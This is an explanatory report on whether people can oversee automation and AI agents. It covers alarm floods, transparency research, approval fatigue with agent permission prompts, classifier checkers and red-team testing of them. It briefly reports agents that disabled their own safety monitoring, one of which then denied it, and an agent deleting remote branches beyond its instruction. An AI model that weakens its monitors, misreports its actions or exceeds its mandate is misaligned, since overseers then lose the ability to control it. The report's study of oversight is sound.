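Accident investigators would recognize some of these types of failure, such as staff getting used to alerts that turn out to be harmless, or each controller assuming that another is dealing with the problem. Others are specific to software. An engineer may withdraw the agent's permission to use a system while a saved credential still lets it in, or may shut the agent down while programs it started keep running. A company can test for both of these software failures today, so describing them is more useful than a general warning about losing control.

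Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. In the first, they looked for gaps in AI companies' published safety policies and in the law. They found rules on who can allow a model to be used internally before a full audit is complete, but none on who can restrict its use afterwards. Somebody inside a company may have that authority without the public knowing. In the second, they examined how ordinary work can gradually weaken safeguards. Under pressure to be productive, a company may grant more exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to find anything and give reviewers more code to check, so that all its safeguards weaken together, much as Uber's did.

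The study does not show that any of these possibilities has happened. The researchers worked from public documents, and they did not rank the hazards because they lacked data on how often such events occur. They acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

The evidence that STPA finds more hazards than older methods is weaker than its supporters' confidence suggests. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that tools such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of failures, rest on outdated assumptions about what causes accidents. Carlucci and colleagues reject fault trees for similar reasons, but did not try them on the AI company they studied. Other researchers keep finding new uses for STPA. Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026), for example, apply it to psychological harm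 to people in self-driving cars in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*. Such studies show that STPA can identify plausible hazards, but not that another method would have missed them.

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2019), Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method for identifying how each component could fail, to a collision-avoidance system for cars. Both methods found nearly all the same kinds of hazard, but FMEA found more component failures and STPA found more software errors. This supports Leveson's claim that STPA is well suited to software, but also suggests that a company would miss some component failures if it dropped FMEA, the older method.

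Counting the hazards a method finds is a poor way to test it. One analysis of an AI company produced either 250 scenarios or about 30, depending on how finely the researchers divided them. A more informative test would be to give teams using different methods the design of a system that later had accidents, without telling them what happened, and see which teams identify those accidents.

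## Can better displays and alarms keep operators in control?

Many of the hazards that a method like STPA identifies are feedback problems. The lamp at Three Mile Island showed only that a valve had been commanded to close, not whether it had closed. The stall warning on Air France flight 447 stopped while the plane was still stalled, and Uber's self-driving software delayed braking without alerting the driver. Designers can usually fix such problems once they find them. Whether the fix keeps operators in control depends on how much a display can help someone who has spent hours with little to do except watch it.

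### Too much automation or too little feedback?

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman thought people blamed automation for accidents that poor feedback had caused. His 1989 paper *The "Problem" of Automation* describes autopilots that hid a growing fault by correcting for it, including the one on the Boeing 747 with the failing engine. In a 1987 case, an airliner was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot kept the plane level by gradually turning the control wheel. Any of the three crew members could have seen the wheel move, but they found the leak only because the flight engineer noticed the level dropping in a fuel tank he wasn't using.

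Norman asked what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. To the captain, the flight would have been just as automatic, but a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably have mentioned it. The autopilot gave no such hint because its designers had required it only to keep the aircraft level. Norman concluded that the automation of his day was at the worst possible level of intelligence, because it could take over from people in normal conditions but couldn't handle every fault or keep the crew informed as a colleague would.

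He also describes a crash that did not involve automation, that of a commuter aircraft landing on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, in 1979. The captain had become incapacitated and may already have died of a heart attack. The first officer did not realise this, because the captain, who was also president of the airline, hardly ever answered him. In a United Airlines study, captains pretended to be incapacitated during simulated landings, and a quarter of the aircraft crashed. Norman is right that a silent human can be as dangerous as a silent autopilot. But the first officer knew the aircraft was too low and had said so, which suggests that he needed the confidence to take over more than he needed information.

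In an informal simulator re-enactment of the fuel leak that Norman took part in, the second officer overlooked the turned wheel even though he had read the report on the original incident. Norman admitted that nobody knew how to design feedback that was informative without being irritating. A programmer could easily make an autopilot report that it was turning the wheel unusually far, but the next fault would involve something else. An AI model could now write the sort of remark a first officer would make, but choosing the few remarks worth a busy crew's attention is still an unsolved problem.

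Norman later put more weight on the limits of human attention. In a 2014 talk, *The Human Side of Automation*, he told a conference on automated vehicles that even highly trained people cannot monitor a system for long periods and then quickly take effective control. He still wanted better feedback, such as beeps that get faster as a parking car approaches an obstacle, but he also wanted drivers to collaborate with the car instead of supervising it. The driver would keep deciding where to turn and how fast to go, while the car handled the exact steering and braking.

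His claim about monitoring is too sweeping. In the 1993 flight simulation, people whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently, at least for a couple of hours. Collaboration also has problems. A driver who is choosing the next turning is awake and involved, but that doesn't tell them whether the car has detected the lorry in front. People may also interfere too much. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) cites a laboratory experiment in which people working with a far more capable machine felt they were contributing too little, and could intervene more often than necessary.

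### Fewer and better alarms

Norman's example of bad feedback was an alarm that sounds whenever a single instrument passes a threshold. One fault in a large plant can set off dozens of these alarms at once.

On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. For several hours afterwards, alarms went off every two or three seconds, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. The operators did not notice that a vessel was filling with liquid. It overflowed, which led to an explosion that injured 26 people. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, reports that operators were cancelling alarms because the alarms were a nuisance, without necessarily recognising what they meant.

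Engineers now roughly define an *alarm flood* by how fast alarms reach an operator. Under IChemE guidance, for example, a flood begins when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The gap between the two limits keeps one flood from being counted as several when the rate hovers around ten. The alarms at Milford Haven came about 25 times as fast as the upper limit. If the two operators had shared them equally and spent ten seconds on each, they would have needed 23 minutes to deal with those 11 minutes of alarms.

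Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, advises in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should be relevant, have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. Engineers can therefore delete alarms that require no action, rank the rest by urgency, and suppress those that follow automatically from another. If a pump stops and the flow, pressure and level in a tank all fall as a result, the computer can report only the pump instead of sounding four alarms. Where a plant relies on a person's response to prevent a major accident, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* describes a class of "highly managed alarms" that need more administration and documentation.

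These measures address the problem at Milford Haven, and removing alarms that are nearly always false gives operators more reason to believe the rest. But suppression can hide a second fault. If the tank in the example is also leaking, the operator needs the level alarm, which the computer has attributed to the pump and suppressed. William Zewe made a similar mistake at Three Mile Island when he attributed the hot pipe to the relief valve's brief opening. Limiting the alarm rate also doesn't guarantee that the right alarms remain, and engineers can define responses only to faults they have thought of.

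### Showing the limits of the process

*Ecological interface design*, which the engineers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, is meant to help operators handle faults that nobody anticipated. They reasoned that designers can't list every fault but do know the physical laws that the plant must obey. If a display shows the relationships that those laws require, a fault will appear as a broken relationship, even if it has never happened before. The operator can also see the relationship directly, without working it out from separate numbers.

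Suppose 10 litres a second flow into a tank and 6 flow out, so the contents should increase by 4 litres a second. An ordinary control room might show the two flows and the level on three dials. An ecological display would show the expected and actual rates of increase as bars side by side. If the tank is gaining only 1 litre a second, the operator can see from the bars that 3 litres a second are unaccounted for. The operator then knows that something is wrong, but not yet whether a pipe has cracked or a flow meter is faulty.

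A similar display could have helped at Three Mile Island, where separate instruments showed the temperature and pressure of the water but none showed that it was boiling. The boiling point falls with pressure, from about 650°F at 2,200 pounds per square inch to about 545°F at 1,000. A display could plot the temperature and pressure as one point on a graph, with a curve marking where water boils. If the pressure of water at 580°F fell from 2,200 to 1,000 pounds per square inch, the operator would see the point cross the curve. That would have contradicted the crew's belief that a high water level meant the system was full.

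The best evidence from real operators matches the theory fairly well. In a 2008 study, Catherine Burns and colleagues tested ecological displays on licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. The displays improved situation awareness in scenarios that no procedure covered, mainly while operators were still detecting the problem, but had no consistent advantage elsewhere. Recovery also takes more than awareness, and an ecological display can mislead operators if its sensors are wrong. The display also needs known laws to show, such as the equation for a tank, and nobody has an equivalent for the work of an AI agent.

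An air traffic experiment supports showing operators the raw situation. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes how 48 people with air traffic control experience used a computer aid that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After several sessions of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring an aircraft too close to a third one. Controllers normally see traffic from above, which makes relative heights hard to judge, so half of the participants also had a side view. Those with the side view coped much better with this first piece of bad advice and knew more about where the aircraft were.

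The side view showed people the traffic, so they could check the advice against something other than the aid, though it did not explain the aid's reasoning. The experiment probably overstates the display's benefit, because the planted error was a conflict in height, which a side view reveals. A designer who doesn't know what the automation will get wrong has to guess which view the operator will need.

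### Showing what the machine is doing

*Transparency* usually means showing the machine's workings. A common scheme has three levels: the machine's goal, the reasons for its course of action, and the predicted outcome. Some designs also show the machine's uncertainty.

Reviews disagree on whether making automation more transparent improves operators' performance. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, examined 17 experiments and found a general trend towards better situation awareness and performance, without added workload, when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. Only nine of the experiments measured situation awareness, and at least 12 used participants who weren't experts in the task. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and others that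 found a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed. But Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. In the abstract of a talk for TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, Rajabiyazdi adds that different ways of applying transparency have produced contradictory results even in similar settings.

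Three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators, which Van de Merwe and colleagues include in their review, suggest one reason for the disagreement. In the first two, the plant displays showed the activity of automatic devices beside the relevant components. Operators found the work less demanding, responded faster to faults and detected more deviations in the plant. Their situation awareness improved only when messages also explained what had failed and why.

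In the third experiment, an automatic system started up the whole plant from cold, and extra displays listed what it had done and was doing. The operators did not respond better to faults, and they noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked its state less often. They may have been watching the displays about the automation when they should have been watching the plant. Information about an automatic system seems to help most when operators can see it while still watching what the system controls.

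### Do explanations reveal wrong answers?

Operators need transparency most when the machine is wrong, but the evidence for it is weakest in those cases. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined six experiments in which a computer recommended one of two unmanned vehicles for a mission and people chose between them. In the two newest experiments, the recommendation was right 80% of the time. A fuller display showed how the computer had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had accounted for.

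The fuller display made people faster and more accurate overall, and they trusted the computer more. They got better at accepting correct advice but not at rejecting wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree in general. Suppose people accept 85% of correct recommendations and reject 60% of wrong ones. If 80 of every 100 recommendations are correct, people make 68 + 12 = 80 correct decisions. If the display raises the acceptance rate for correct recommendations to 90%, they make 84 correct decisions but still follow eight of the 20 wrong recommendations.

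Anyone could have caught the computer's errors by comparing the map with the graph that explained the computer's scores. If the computer had missed rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph. The software could not highlight the missing symbol, because if it had detected the rain, it would have included it in the scores. An explanation usually comes from the same process as the answer, so it tends to repeat the answer's errors and make them more persuasive.

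Operators can also rely on explanations instead of checking the automation's advice. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports a related experiment in which people checked the automation more and rejected more of its wrong advice when a mistake would have serious consequences. Greater transparency reduced their checking and eliminated the extra time they spent on risky decisions, but did not make them more accurate.

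Telling operators how reliable the machine is has not solved the problem either. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found that displaying the computer's confidence in each recommendation did not help people use its advice more accurately. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes an experiment in which information about an AI's accuracy made people worse at detecting cancer, because they relied on the AI too much. In principle, people can use low confidence scores to decide which answers to check, but this does not help them catch wrong answers with high scores.

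The largest body of evidence concerns *explainable AI*, such as systems that show which features of a case influenced the AI's answer. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, compared people who saw only an AI's answer with people who also saw an explanation, using data from 7,706 participants. The average benefit of the explanation was tiny (*g* = 0.09). A typical person with explanations did better than about 54% of the people without them, where 50% would mean no benefit. The benefit was even smaller in the better experiments.

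| Risk of bias in the experiment | Average benefit of adding explanations (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Low | +0.05 |
| Some concerns | +0.11 |
| High | +0.28 |

The figure for the low-risk experiments could be due to chance. Haag also found no significant difference between kinds of explanation, such as listing the important features or showing similar cases. Haag analysed only how accurately people sorted cases into categories, so explanations may still help people learn or investigate a complaint afterwards. But a company that adds explanations to an AI has no good reason to assume that its reviewers will catch more mistakes.

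### Handing tasks back and forth

A different approach is *adaptive automation*, which takes over tasks when the operator is overloaded and returns them when the operator has time. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of studies published since 2000, found that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance.

To do this, the computer has to estimate how busy the operator is. It can count the operator's errors, but by then they may already have caused some harm. Conklin and colleagues report that body sensors and eye trackers can identify a high workload with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory, but few crews would want to wear them. The researchers propose using information that a submarine already records. If the boat is tracking more than 15 other vessels, for example, or has manoeuvred three times in the past hour, the software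 would classify the crew as busy and hold back minor security alerts. It would hold back alerts less readily whenever the boat's communications were active, because an attack is more likely then.

Nobody has tested this proposal, and its designers warn that it could train operators to approve whatever the machine decides. They would therefore log every alert the software handled alone and require operators to review a sample regularly.

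Adaptive automation is also difficult to time. A machine that takes over during the busiest period helps the operator when help is most welcome, but the operator then loses touch with the task just as the situation becomes difficult. The operator must also adjust to a change of control at every transfer. If the computer decides when transfers happen, the operator may not know which tasks the computer is doing, a form of mode confusion. Returning work to operators during quiet periods is safer and keeps them in practice. This resembles Bainbridge's suggestion that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, and engineers could do it on a fixed timetable, without sensors.

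### Making people decide first

The last approach deliberately makes advice harder to accept without thinking, by adding features called *cognitive forcing functions*. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in an experiment with 199 participants. In one design, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's. In another, they had to wait for the AI's answer, and in the third, they saw it only if they requested it. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they immediately saw the AI's answer and an explanation.

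Users also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. On average, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so the designs may do the least for people who are most inclined to accept an answer without checking it.

Asking people to decide before they see the system's answer has the clearest rationale, because they form an independent opinion and any disagreement shows which cases deserve a second look. A permission prompt from an AI agent makes the user stop without requiring them to form an opinion. Deciding first protects only partly against wrong advice. In the 2025 radiography study, wrong feedback lowered people's accuracy even though they had already given their own answers.

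Letting people request information seems less promising. Tatasciore and colleagues thought people might study the fuller display more carefully if they had chosen to see it. Participants asked for it on only 41% of missions, and in the second experiment almost a quarter never did. In the first, they asked more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. They were no more accurate with this choice than without it. People may therefore not look for help where mistakes matter most, although this was not a direct test of a forcing function, because everyone saw the recommendation.

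Forcing functions also take time. Suppose an AI is wrong in one case in 100, and reviewers would normally miss every error. If making doctors decide before they see the AI's answer adds a minute per case and catches half of these errors, a hospital spends 200 minutes of doctors' time for each extra error it catches. That time is well spent if the error is a missed cancer, but not if it is a misspelt address. A hospital could save time by using forcing functions only for serious decisions, or for a random sample of cases.

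### What design has and hasn't fixed

Better design has helped most when operators were looking for the right information and couldn't find it, and in those cases Norman was right about feedback. Engineers know how to prevent many alarm floods, show that water is boiling, and display whether an aircraft will level off. Such improvements would have helped the crews at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven, and they don't require anyone to be more vigilant.

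Better displays and alarms have done much less for operators who have stopped looking, or who are shown a plausible explanation for a machine's wrong output. A better display also can't give a driver more time when a collision is only a second or two away. The side view of air traffic and the design that makes people decide before they see the machine's answer are promising because they give operators a way to disagree with the machine's output. Both become harder to provide as machines take on work that people can't easily observe or do themselves.

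Users' opinions are a poor guide to which designs work. People trusted the computer more with a display that made them more likely to agree with it, and gave low ratings to designs that made them check its answers. A company that asks its staff which interface they prefer may therefore choose the one with which they catch the fewest errors. It would learn more by putting wrong answers into a realistic simulation of the work and counting how many its staff correct.

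## Can people supervise AI agents?

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to clean up a project's old branches, which are parallel copies that people use to try out changes. The agent may propose a plan before it starts. While it works, it may send *permission prompts*, which are requests to approve an action before the agent takes it. It logs the commands it runs, then hands over the finished work. The programmer can check the agent at any of these points, but every check can miss problems.

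| What the user checks | When | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Before the work starts | Anything the agent does differently |
| A permission prompt | Before a single action | What the action sets off, and how it fits with earlier ones |
| The log | During the work or afterwards | A mistake among hundreds of harmless steps |
| The finished work | At the end | Actions that leave no trace in the result |

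The last gap is that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, the copies a team keeps on a server. Someone who reviewed only the remaining code might have found nothing wrong with it.

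*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners set limits in advance, follow the agent as it works or review the result, and that how closely they supervise depends on the risk, their trust in the agent and the time they have. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, experienced users of Anthropic's Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. They have moved from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary (being "on the loop"). That may be a sensible use of their attention, but they can interrupt only when they notice a problem.

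### Why people approve almost everything

A permission prompt gives the user a veto over each action, which is useful only if the user can tell what the action will do. Prompts usually show the command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a file called setup.py. Approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

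The researchers analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative; some cases involved both. The reports show how prompts fail but not how often, because people rarely report damage that a prompt prevented.

People who answer many permission prompts stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which is known as *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company had earlier reported 93%.

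A high approval rate is consistent with careful review. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. The ways users avoid the permission prompts are better evidence of how closely they supervise the agent. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned the prompts off at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Many users have also written rules that let the agent run anything in Python. Such a rule allows almost everything, even though it names only one programming language, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

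Users are much more critical of plans and reject 39% of them. This suggests that people judge plans more actively than single commands. That is plausible, because a plan describes the work in ordinary language and arrives before the agent has done anything, when changing course is easy. But the rejection rate doesn't show that people are good at finding dangers in plans, since a user may reject a plan for other reasons, such as a button in the wrong place.

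### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would notice a dangerous request. The testers were hired through a research company for a coding study and worked in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because the command never ran.

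The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its *classifier*, an AI model that decides whether an action is safe enough to go ahead. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that only the classifier blocked 800 of the commands, and only a tester blocked 6. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
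|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier could each block a command, together they would have stopped 943. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the success rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers caught about 5% of the commands the classifier missed (6 of 116) and about 15% of those it caught. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Apparently the commands that fooled the classifier were also harder for people. In this experiment, people and the classifier had little of the advantage that doctors and AI models gain from making different mistakes. However, Anthropic did not publish how many different commands it used, so the misses may have come from a few difficult ones.

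Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking fastest from the start. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may not have read the prompt, and others may not have understood it. Shorter sessions could help people who have stopped reading, but people who don't understand a command need a clearer prompt.

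The experiment has important limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results a week before it began making the classifier the default for most of its subscribers. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. That probably made them less careful, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Developers at work have more at stake, but some have also answered thousands of harmless prompts, so the true figure for them could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

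People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people who don't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven.

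This is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, even though many of the actions were much less dangerous. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most. An employer can copy the plain language and the short session, but the high rate of out-of-bounds actions is harder to reproduce because a working agent should rarely request one.

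### Does reviewing the finished work catch more?

A programmer could check the result instead of the individual commands. *Looks Fine to Me* tested this with 36 people who did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that the automatic checks missed, and sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail.

The participants readily noticed faults that triggered a failed check, but often missed those that didn't, while feeling very confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. Much of the detection therefore depended on the automatic checks. People were useful once something had shown them where to look, but employers usually expect more than that when they ask someone to review code.

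In interviews with 12 people, some said they had decided to check the AI's work less. One had examined it closely at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became careful again only after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of reviewers at work, analysed 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, mostly in the first half of 2025. Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten such submissions. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

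On the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone. Yu and colleagues think reviewers most likely got used to the agents' work and inspected it less, especially since those who became more approving also tended to write fewer comments.

That evidence is weaker than it seems, because better code also gets more approvals and needs fewer comments. The researchers acknowledge that the agents received updates during the study, and they had no direct measure of code quality. Reviewers who relaxed as the agents improved were behaving sensibly. Showing that reviewers relaxed too much would require counting the faults in the code they approved.

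### Does overseeing make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise an agent do less of the work themselves and have fewer reasons to question it, so they gradually lose the knowledge and critical habits that supervision requires. This extends Bainbridge's argument about operators to everyone who uses an agent, including people who don't think of themselves as operators.

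Studies of skill loss give this claim some support, mostly for people who are still learning. The studies of approvals support only the narrower claim that people pay less attention after many prompts or reviews. A tester who blocks fewer commands after 50 prompts, or a reviewer who writes fewer comments after 50 reviews, may still be able to find a fault when asked to look for one.

Developers commonly train AI models on people's reactions, and often evaluate agents by whether users are satisfied. If a tired user approves a plan without reading it, the developer may count the approval as a success. Training then rewards whatever makes approval easy, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that a user can skim. These make the next user less likely to look closely, and the resulting approvals go back into training. Without anyone intending it, an agent might even learn which of its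 failures users are unlikely to notice.

Anthropic's figures suggest that a user's approval may give developers only weak evidence that a command was safe. If users approve 97% of harmless commands and, like the testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval lowers the odds that a command was dangerous by only about 11% (0.864/0.97 ≈ 0.89). Training on such approvals would therefore barely discourage dangerous actions.

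Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and don't show that it has occurred in any agent on the market. A developer can break the loop by comparing approvals with an independent measure, such as whether the approved work later had to be undone.

They propose remedies for developers and for the organisations that use agents. Developers could have agents ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, and let users review related changes as a group once they are finished. Reviewing changes as a group fits the finding that people judge whole plans more actively than single commands. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding reviewers for the amount they approve. They could also ensure that the person who approves an agent's work doesn't benefit from approving it.

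One of the most useful proposals is to plant known errors and see whether the reviewer finds them. Anthropic's experiment was, in effect, a large test of this kind, and a company that repeated it would also give its staff some practice at finding rare faults. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may try to improve their scores rather than review well. A reviewer who knows that managers count missed errors could reject more work, including work that has no errors.

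They also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long task, which is harder. Agents also change too quickly for habits to settle. This is reasonable, but it underestimates how much people can adapt. The experienced Claude Code users who approve automatically and interrupt more often have already found a different way to supervise, though nobody knows whether they interrupt at the right moments.

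Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but they dispute another objection, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. They say that a tired person won't read a better explanation and that a wrong explanation can mislead. The experiments on explanations support them. An interface also can't fix a job that gives one person too much to review.

The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI systems do what people want. The reply is that this relies on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, that an agent flexible enough to serve different users will sometimes misjudge what one of them wants, and that training on human preferences can't replace oversight if the people giving the preferences have stopped paying attention. These are good reasons not to abandon oversight now, but they don't show that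 a person has to do all of it.

### The case for machine checkers

The strongest alternative is to have machines check each action while people decide what agents may do. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy thousands of agents, far more than people could supervise one command at a time.

Broadly, Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files, and edit files within the project, without approval. A classifier checks most other actions. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action flagged at that stage. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

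The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not use them to get an action approved. Human reviewers often read the explanation instead of the action.

The two-step design shows what it costs to avoid false alarms. The table gives the results from an early version.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
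|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

For every 10,000 harmless actions, the second step reduces false alarms from 850 to 40, but it also lets through a larger number of dangerous actions. The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. Users should know better than the classifier what they meant, which is a good reason to consult them about such cases.

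Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The sessions were also not a representative sample.

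### Can people set the boundaries?

Anthropic lets customers list the servers they trust and add actions the classifier must never allow. Setting these rules once, in advance, should be easier than making hundreds of hurried decisions. Yan tested this with another group, who wrote standing rules before the simulated day began. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information), they chose "allow", "ask" or "never".

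Participants who wrote rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that approved every action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Having written rules may have made them feel protected. But Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. Not every approval was a mistake, since a traveller may be glad to be offered $12 of insurance.

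The participants were reluctant to commit themselves in advance, and developers who let an agent run any Python program give it far too much freedom. Both groups set boundaries that did little to limit the agent. A company's security staff could probably write better rules, because they have more time and know which systems matter.

In a third group, an AI model reviewed the 18 actions first and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the request. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. A checker that leaves the decision to a person can therefore flag every unwanted action and prevent only about half of them. Blocking flagged actions outright would prevent more, but would sometimes stop people from doing what they want.

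### Who notices when the checker fails?

Bainbridge's point about alarms applies here too, because a machine that checks an agent also needs checking. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* is a guide to a system that watches for agents acting against their users' intentions. It warns that the system can miss problems and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. The system runs alongside the agent, so it may raise a concern only after an action is complete, and stopping the agent doesn't undo completed actions. Anthropic likewise recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

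Both companies fall back on people for the decisions that matter most. This could work if such decisions are rare and clearly marked, and the reviewer has time to investigate. But the kind of approval that Anthropic measured isn't enough, because people let through more than 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

Human reviewers sometimes stop an agent. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 *Incident Report* describes a human maintainer rejecting malicious code that an agent had tried to insert into a public software project.

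Checkers can also fail because the agents they watch interfere with them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that two agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one then denied doing so.

Reading through the actions a checker has allowed is an inefficient way to find its mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the checker misses 11% of those, only about one allowed action in 9,000 is dangerous. A person who inspected allowed actions at random, and recognised danger as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, would find about one mistake in every 67,000 actions.

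Giving the checker actions known to be dangerous is much more efficient. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this for Anthropic by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo kept others secret to test whether the improvement carried over. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

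Repeated tests of this kind would also reveal a checker that had stopped working, as long as the agents could not tamper with the tests. People are more likely to do well at testing a checker than at approving commands all day, because they know there is something to find and can take their time. But they still have to think of the right attacks, because a checker can pass every test and then miss a kind of damage that nobody tested for.

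## Do laws that require human oversight ask for something people can do?

OpenAI and Anthropic advise users to approve an AI agent's most consequential actions themselves. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will soon require companies to design *high-risk* systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include software used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025).

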